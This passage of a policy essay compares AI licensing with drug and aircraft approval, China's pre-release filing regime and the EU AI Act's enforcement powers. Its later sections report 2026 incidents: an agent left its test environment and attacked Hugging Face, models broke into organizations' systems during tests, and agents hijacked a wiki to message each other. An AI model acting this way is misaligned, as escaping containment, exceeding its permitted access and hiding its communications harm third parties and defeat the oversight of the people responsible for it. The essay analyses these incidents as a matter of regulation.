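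Fees worked less well for generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other companies may sell after a patent expires. A 1984 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each generic but set no consequence for missing the deadline, and the agency rarely met it. Congress introduced fees for generics in 2012, but the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 months by 2015. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 fees succeeded because companies, patients and the agency all gained from faster decisions, whereas faster approval of generics took money from established sellers. An AI agency might face a similar problem if leading developers paid its fees and benefited from slow reviews of their rivals.

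Review is only a small part of the time needed to bring a drug to market. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study, gives 6 to 12 months for review and six to seven years for clinical trials. The newsletter essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. Most of those years go to discovery and trials, which an AI license would not have to require. Even so, a review as long as the FDA's would take up half or more of such a model's useful life.

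### Delegated checks and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification, on which *Certified Safe* based its proposal, depends even more on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of airliner, but it has far fewer engineers than the companies it regulates, so it delegates many checks to units inside those companies. The members of Boeing's unit are Boeing employees, but they act on the FAA's behalf when they confirm that a design meets the rules.

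The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as a new version of a 1960s aircraft. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading caused the software to force the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

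Later investigations traced the failure to the years before certification. Boeing first designed MCAS to make small corrections at high speed, but during development it extended the software to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. Key FAA officials did not know about these changes. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and correct it within seconds, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software.

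The FAA also responded too slowly once the aircraft was in service. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Delegation can work, since American passenger airlines operated under much the same system from February 2009 to January 2025 without an accident that killed more than one person on board. The government could hardly hire enough engineers to check every part itself, but it needs enough expertise to know which parts it should check. The FAA left much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing without understanding how powerful the software had become. In response, a 2020 law required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information and gave the FAA more control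 over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

An AI regulator would probably depend on developers at least as much as aviation regulators depend on manufacturers, since developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models. The surprise retests in *Certified Safe* could expose false results, but they would not by themselves catch a problem like MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software, where officials did not know there was something new to test. A developer would also have to report significant changes during training, and the agency would need staff who could recognize their importance.

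### How far the comparison with AI holds

The FDA makes companies show that the drug they sell is the same as the one they tested. That check would provide less assurance for AI, because fine-tuning (further training) and new tools can change a model after approval, and a new prompt can draw out an ability the testers missed. The effects of drugs can also depend on how people use them. In the 1960s, an estimated 3,500 children died after using inhalers with an unusually concentrated form of isoproterenol, a common asthma drug. Gieringer doubts that tests before sale could have found the danger, because the deaths were linked to excessive use. AI therefore needs monitoring after approval even more than drugs do, and it would make less sense to approve a model once and rely on that decision for years. An authority would need rules about which changes require another review, and it could enforce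 them far more easily on a company that runs its own model than on people who have downloaded the weights.

Drug and AI tests also measure different things. A phase 3 trial shows what happens to patients, often by comparing those who take the drug with those who don't. An AI test usually shows what a model can do, such as find a flaw in a program, but not how much harm criminals would cause with that ability. Researchers couldn't measure that harm in a trial, because they would have to give criminals a dangerous model.

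The closest equivalent in drug approval to testing an AI model for dangerous skills is a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory sign that officials accept because it is likely to predict a benefit. The FDA has approved most HIV drugs because they lower the level of virus in the blood, on condition that the company continues its studies and confirms that patients benefit. If the studies don't confirm this, the agency can withdraw approval. No similar studies confirm that a model's score on a biology test predicts harm, and nobody wants to wait for an attack to find out. Licensing could still make developers test more, as it does with drug companies, but the results would be weaker evidence about the harm that officials want to prevent. The tests may also fail to detect a dangerous skill.

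Drug reviewers can compare benefits and risks because each drug has a stated use. Reviewers can assess some AI products the same way. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. But a frontier model might help one person diagnose a disease and another write software, and no authority could add up all these benefits before release. Officials who already give too little weight to the harm from delay would find it even easier to ignore without an estimate.

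Gieringer's alternative to drug approval works less well for AI. He would let companies sell new drugs with clear warnings, so that patients could decide with their doctors whether to take the risk. This is a serious option for drugs because the patient who hopes to benefit also bears the risk. But the victims of a cyberattack have no say in whether the attacker uses an AI model. His proposal therefore suits a chatbot's ordinary errors better than the severe harms that licensing is supposed to prevent.

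Drug companies test a new drug on a few people and then on larger groups, and AI developers could do something similar. A developer could give a model to a small number of trusted users, then to a larger group, and release it generally only if no serious problem appeared. This would reveal common faults and some kinds of misuse. It would be less likely to reveal the risk of a rare catastrophe, and the early users would probably not include the people most likely to cause one.

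Delaying a product can also push people toward unreviewed substitutes. In his study of COVID-19 vaccines, Mulligan argues that people waiting for approval turned to potentially harmful remedies that did not have to go through the FDA. AI users have closer substitutes, since open models trail the frontier by only about four months. Users who could not wait for a licensed model might switch to one that no authority had examined.

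## China's mandatory filing before release

Since 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public has normally had to complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before launch. Officials have handled more than a thousand filings. The system therefore offers evidence on whether a government can review AI before release without stopping the industry, although the reviewers look mainly for prohibited speech.

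### Who must file

The filing duty comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They also cover companies that offer their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the models.

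Companies, universities and other bodies are exempt if they develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. In this respect, the Chinese system resembles the deployment license that Anderljung and colleagues thought inadequate on its own.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but in practice it covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal practice note from August 2026, explains how the duty differs between companies. A company that trains its own model, or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers, needs a full filing to offer it to the public. A company whose app only calls an already filed model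 needs just a simpler registration with the local CAC office. A tool for a company's own staff normally needs neither. No public rule specifies how much fine-tuning turns a filed model into a new one that needs its own filing.

### How a filing works

The CAC has added a second, much stricter filing procedure for generative AI to the one in the Measures. The procedure in the Measures looks more like registration than licensing. It is based on 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies 10 working days after launch to file, and Article 17 does not explicitly require a company to wait for approval. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, in which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office.

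The most detailed public account of the second procedure comes from a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, relied on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. A filing typically goes as follows:

1. The company files its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests its training data and its model against a technical standard. It then submits a security self-assessment, the user agreement, its rules for the workers who label data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
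3. It gives provincial officials accounts on the unreleased service so that they can question the model.
4. If the answers don't satisfy the officials, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once the filing succeeds, the CAC adds the service to a public list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number to its users.

The interviews took place between April and June 2024, and the lawyers warned that the procedure kept changing. They disagreed about whether the provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation, also reports that officials question the models themselves, with many questions about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of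 a company in Hangzhou said that the company's tests had taken months of trial and error.

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this a license. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made the process more like licensing. The account of repeated tests supports Sheehan, at least for companies that need the full filing. If officials can keep a service off the market by refusing its filing, the filing is a license as Guha and colleagues use the term.

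The Chinese central government has authorized regulators to penalize companies that skip the filing by issuing warnings, ordering corrections or suspending the service. Regulators can also have noncompliant foreign services blocked. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign with unfiled models among its first targets. According to Mondaq, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That figure covers several kinds of violations, so it does not show how many companies had failed to file.

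### The pass marks

The technical standard has had two main versions. The first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, and is often cited by its number, TC260-003. The second, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since November 1, 2025. Some of the companies tested under it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped draft it.

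The standard tells a company what to check and what result to reach.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
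| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which an overcautious model might avoid. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, and update the list every week and the question banks every month.

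These requirements appear to have changed little since 2024. Bit Wise reported in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that a May 2024 draft of the national standard largely replicated TC260-003 and already had the 2,000-question bank and the 95 percent refusal rate. The draft was a recommended standard, which is not legally binding, but companies have little choice in practice because they need to document their compliance to complete a filing.

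Meeting the published marks may not be enough. The technology company NetEase said provincial offices often demanded higher scores, and it advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. NetEase sells compliance services, so it had a commercial interest in making the process sound difficult, but its advice is consistent with the lawyers' accounts of repeated rounds.

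A company runs the standard's tests itself or chooses an outside firm to run them. The company could hide unsuitable training data from the regulator, and the officials' own questioning might not reveal it. Nobody outside the process knows exactly what officials ask or what score they require.

### What the tests measure

China requires companies to reach set scores on a benchmark before they release a service, and officials can keep the service off the market until they are satisfied. The benchmark measures whether a model produces prohibited content, not how dangerous its abilities are.

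The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls violations of socialist core values, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, compared with 20 for each of the others, and the test of what a model should refuse has to cover only those 17.

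No item on the list covers a model's ability to break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. A question about bomb-making could fit under terrorism or illegal content, but the result would show only whether the model gave a forbidden answer, not how much it could help a determined attacker. The standard's cybersecurity rules, such as regular checks for hidden backdoors, protect the service from attack and do not measure the model's ability to attack others.

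The 90 percent pass mark is also better suited to screening content than to screening for dangerous capabilities. A model that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions can still pass. Regulators may tolerate that rate for offensive remarks, especially since other filters catch some of them, but even one correct answer to a request for weapon instructions could be too many.

The earlier document, TC260-003, went slightly further. It told developers to pay attention to whether models could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but gave no details on how to test for this. The draft national standard dropped the passage, and the final list of risks does not restore it. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that regulators have responded little to weak results from leading Chinese companies on tests of such dangers.

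China has started to address these dangers through other rules. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes a May 2026 policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A mandatory safety standard for agents is still being prepared. On October 16, the Commerce Ministry proposed restricting exports of leading AI models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the criteria would include having 2 trillion weights and ranking in the world's top 10. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register covered exports in advance while the proposal is under discussion. This registration is a second requirement, but it applies to transfers abroad and not to release to the Chinese public.

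The export proposal, which included a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, may have done more than the filing system to limit models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with reduced offensive skills soon after the proposal. By then, the filing rules had been in force for three years. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because the companies had other reasons to be careful. In October, for instance, security researchers reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries.

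### Numbers, waiting times and small firms

The latest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Bit Wise, Mondaq, TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| Date | Services with a full filing | Apps registered locally |
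|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 34 full filings a month between August 2024 and April 2026, and about 63 a month over the next six months. These are counts of services, not of models or companies. The enforcement campaign probably brought in some companies that had not filed before. Other reports give a total of more than 6,000 filings, but that includes entries from a separate register of content-generating algorithms.

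Local subsidies also inflate the count. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, found that dozens of cities offered one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Some companies may have filed a model mainly to collect the money.

Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months for a new model and two to three months for an app built on an existing one. These are unofficial estimates, and cases vary widely. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator and don't provide for automatic approval if it fails to respond, so a slow review delays the launch. A four-month review would take up roughly a third of the time an AI model often stays current.

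Small firms face the same requirements as Alibaba. A ChinaTalk writer posed as the founder of a student start-up and contacted agents who sell help with filings. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan, or about $2,000 to $11,000. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and expected the review to take about four months. ChinaTalk estimates that a failed application could stretch the process to a year. The fee is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and a subsidy may cover it, but a start-up could run out of money while it waits. It can avoid the full process by building on a filed model and registering locally. Local registrations rose by 425 between April and October 2026, more than full filings did, which suggests that many companies take this route.

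The CAC publishes only successful filings, so these figures don't show how strict it is. The 1,245 services could have come from 1,300 applications or from 5,000. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can always change its model and try again. Some companies may still be revising and reapplying, and others may have given up. In May 2024, the news outlet 36Kr estimated that only about 45 percent of China's 305 models had completed a filing. This is not a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have meant to release them.

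Outsiders have no list of refusals and the reasons for them, so they can't estimate how many acceptable services the system has held back. They can't count false approvals either, because they don't know what the officials tested.

### Whether filing slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have released models quickly under this system. The Straits Times reported that they made significant progress in closing the gap with American leaders in the summer of 2026. This is good evidence that mandatory review has not severely hampered the industry. It doesn't show that the review didn't slow developers at all, since nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it.

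The review also covers fewer releases than it first appears to. According to Qian, the register generally lists model families rather than individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, but it does not define "important". In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one existing filing. Officials may discuss updates with companies privately, but there is little sign that each new version goes through the full process again.

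Developers can also publish a model's weights without treating the release as the launch of a Chinese service. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared the versions that Chinese companies posted on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, with the CAC-approved versions offered in China. The posted versions let researchers avoid the keyword filters. A company waiting for its filing might therefore still be able to reach users abroad.

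The timing of new filings is the clearest sign of delay. Qian found that completed filings for new models surged about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and completed filings for apps surged after about three months. Both gaps are consistent with the estimated review times, but they also include the time companies needed to build their products.

China's record is therefore a poor guide to the burden of pre-clearance for every model. Qian names ten models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released in 2025, and all ten fall under three entries in the register. Under pre-clearance, each would have needed its own approval. If every review had taken two to five months, a company could have finished its next model while the previous one was still under review.

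## The EU AI Act: binding duties without prior approval

The EU AI Act places legal duties on companies that develop frontier models, but it does not require them to get a license or the European Commission's approval before releasing one. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to investigate and fine these companies. Stan (2026) reported in the news article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It may be able to do so in some cases, but the Act does not make a developer wait for the result. A developer can go ahead if the Commission does not respond to a notification, whereas a service in China stays off the market if the regulator does not respond to a filing.

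### One model's path through the Act

The EU AI Act's strictest rules on general-purpose AI apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. This classification depends mainly on training compute. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore classifies it as having systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

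A developer can estimate the computation before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over it.

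*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, then requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. A company that has planned its training run in detail may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run begins.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An earlier Commission guide lists test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools among the criteria. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. None of these steps is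 an approval, and Article 52 does not require the developer to stop training or postpone the release in the meantime.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- **Evaluation.** The developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.
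- **Mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- **Incident reports.** It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, "without undue delay".
- **Security.** It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure against attack.

Unlike China's standard, the EU's duties set no pass mark. The developer decides how much risk is tolerable and must defend that decision if the AI Office questions it. This makes the rules easier to apply to dangers that nobody can yet measure well, but gives a careless developer more room to argue that it has complied.

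The Act also covers some models that a company never sells separately. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model normally counts as on the market once its developer builds it into one of its own products. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. The EU rules may therefore reach internal uses that Chinese companies can keep outside the filing system.

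### The Code of Practice

The duties in Article 55 are broad, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Article 55(2) lets a developer rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard is available. A developer that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

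Under the safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It then prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for each new model and must submit it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In some circumstances, the developer can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report, so the AI Office may not receive the full report until about three weeks after customers get the model.

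The code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first incident report. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first companies to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but rejected those on transparency and copyright, which suggests that the dispute was not mainly about testing for catastrophic risk. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. In guidance on its new powers, the European Commission reported that most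 of the relevant developers had signed and were applying the code.

### Powers to inspect, restrict and fine

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, with special rules for older models. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, but it now has four main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
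| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information must be insufficient, or the aim must be to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance or risk reduction, or that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The request must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher amount when turnover exceeds 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 600 million euros.

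An evaluation under Article 92 could involve much more than a questionnaire. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, allows the European Commission to request access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. It can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't see how officials are testing the model. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must check the expert's contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

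Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" measures, including a model's withdrawal, but it can fine a developer that ignores a request. The AI Office can talk to the developer before the Commission makes a request. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. This gives developers a reason to cooperate early and may produce safeguards faster than a contested fine would.

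The closest thing to a barrier before release is a clause on interim measures in the implementing regulation. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a company from putting a model on the market while it investigates. It must find that the developer appears to have broken the law, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. This resembles a court injunction more than a license, because the Commission has to know about the release in time and act on its own initiative. Since the Commission also needs an apparent breach, a developer that had met all its duties but still had a dangerous model would be harder to stop.

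### The assessment that does come before sale

Some of the confusion about licensing probably comes from the Act's separate rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. The company usually carries out this assessment itself, but an outside body must take part for some biometric systems and for AI in certain products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

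The rules apply to a particular system rather than to the model behind it. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model will have to assess the tool, but the model's developer will not need a certificate for the model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments dated July 8, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The separate duties for general-purpose models remained in force.

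### The first requests for information

The enforcement powers took effect just after two serious incidents. In mid-July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* describes both incidents. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when the powers took effect.

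The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers prevented people or an AI from stealing their models. They also asked how much access developers gave outside testers, how they responded to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release.

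A spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about 20 had to answer questions about copyright and training data. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. It did not name any recipients at first, but in an October interview carried by Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

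These requests show how a binding duty differs in practice from a voluntary review. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, states that the AI Office acted after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Under the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, American officials could only have asked again. The European requests still leave room for delay. They were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv explains that a company that did not answer would get another request before it risked a fine.

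OpenAI has also filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over and used to send messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the incident happened in the spring, but the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report promptly. The filing shows that the Act can produce an official record of an incident, but the public may not be able to read it.

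By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced a fine or ordered any developer to restrict a model under these powers. Four months is a short time for a new authority, particularly since the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The Commission has so far shown that it is willing to question developers, but not what it will do if their answers are unsatisfactory.

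### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The summer incidents also exposed a legal uncertainty. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Digital SME, an association of small technology companies, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. In its view, OpenAI therefore had a duty to secure the model and report serious incidents, wherever the model was running.

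The second argument is persuasive for a released model, since Article 55 explicitly covers risks from development as well as use. It is weaker for a model that has never been on the market. If the exemption applies fully to such models, the Act could require a developer to give notice of a training run but not to report an attack the resulting model carried out during a test. Only a court can settle the question, though the Commission could clarify its view sooner. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the matter as unresolved.

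### Staff, costs and delayed releases

The AI Office had about 140 staff before its new powers took effect, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is about four people for each of the roughly 10 companies that received the safety questions, and these staff also have to write guidance and follow the research. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that they have support from a panel of 60 independent experts and from a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the models had become so advanced that evaluating them took a lot of expertise and time.

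The Commission does not want to rely only on what developers report. It plans to build secure test environments and examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026). Until the environments are ready, the AI Office will probably have to depend heavily on the developers' own results, much as the American aviation regulator depends on manufacturers.

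Developers have published little about what compliance costs them, but the cost of crossing the threshold indicates roughly who has to comply. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and data. A company that can spend this much on one training run can afford some testing and paperwork, though the work may take specialists away from other tasks. Most start-ups that adapt an existing model stay outside these duties, because under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

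There is also little firm evidence that the Act's rules for frontier models have delayed releases in Europe. The best-known delays had other causes. In June 2024, Apple postponed several AI features in the EU because of a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Meta withheld some Llama models the following month amid a dispute over data protection. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to two Anthropic models because of an American national security order, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported. The AI Act may still have contributed to delays that companies did not explain. Such delays are hard to measure because there is no approval process to record them, and a company can hold a model back for several reasons at once.

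### Is computation the right trigger?

DeepSeek's V3 shows how poorly computation can predict a model's abilities. According to its technical report, V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 was among the strongest open models when it appeared in December 2024. A larger but less efficient model could be less capable and still cross the threshold, and its developer would then have to do more testing or persuade the Commission that the model was an exception.

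The gap is likely to grow as developers find ways to get more from the same amount of training. A model can also become more useful if it spends longer on each answer or if its developer connects it to better tools, and neither requires a large new training run. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but raising it would miss more models that pose systemic risk, and lowering it would cover more models that don't.

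Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only decides which developers have to look more closely at their models. It does not declare a model dangerous or keep it off the market, so a mistake does much less harm than wrongly refusing a license. The Commission can also correct mistakes by accepting a developer's objections or designating a smaller model. This reply is a good answer to the complaint about burdens, particularly when the smallest affected training runs cost millions of dollars. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because the evidence needed to designate one may appear only after its release.

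Some developers would prefer to rely more on their own standards. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September 2026 that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cyber risks without a race to cut corners. The Code of Practice already gives companies much of this freedom, since they write their own frameworks and choose many of their own tests, but it adds an authority that can demand to see the results. The summer incidents took place at two companies that had signed the code, so they are evidence against relying on good intentions alone and also evidence that binding duties do not prevent every failure.

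### Do duties without a gate act too late?

People who favor licensing, by contrast, complain that even a company that follows the code can deliver its safety report on the day of release, and 40 specialists can't evaluate a frontier model overnight. If the report reveals a serious danger, millions of people may be using the model before the Commission decides what to do. If the model's weights have been published, withdrawal would come too late. Virkkunen told the German press agency dpa that a company should not market a system it considers very dangerous, but under the Act the company is the first to decide whether its system is too dangerous to market.

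The Act does offer some protection before release. Notification can give the AI Office months of warning, and the developer must already be assessing and reducing the risks by the time it puts the model on the market. The threat of a fine also influences the developer before release if it expects the Commission to enforce the Act. This approach suits ordinary commercial models well because the developer runs them on its own computers, wants to keep its European customers, and can change or switch off the model if a problem appears.

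Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the agent was still being tested. To prevent it, the authority would have needed control over security during development, as in the development license proposed by Anderljung and colleagues. The AI Office already has a security duty to enforce, at least for released models, and it can inspect without first setting up a procedure to approve every new version. If it had to approve each version with its present staff, harmless models would probably have to wait too.

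The remaining case for prior approval is limited to models whose release cannot be reversed and which could cause severe harm within days. Evaluating these models after release is little help, and the power to take interim measures depends on an apparent breach of the law. The Commission could reduce this gap by insisting on complete safety reports several weeks before such a release, which the code does not currently require.

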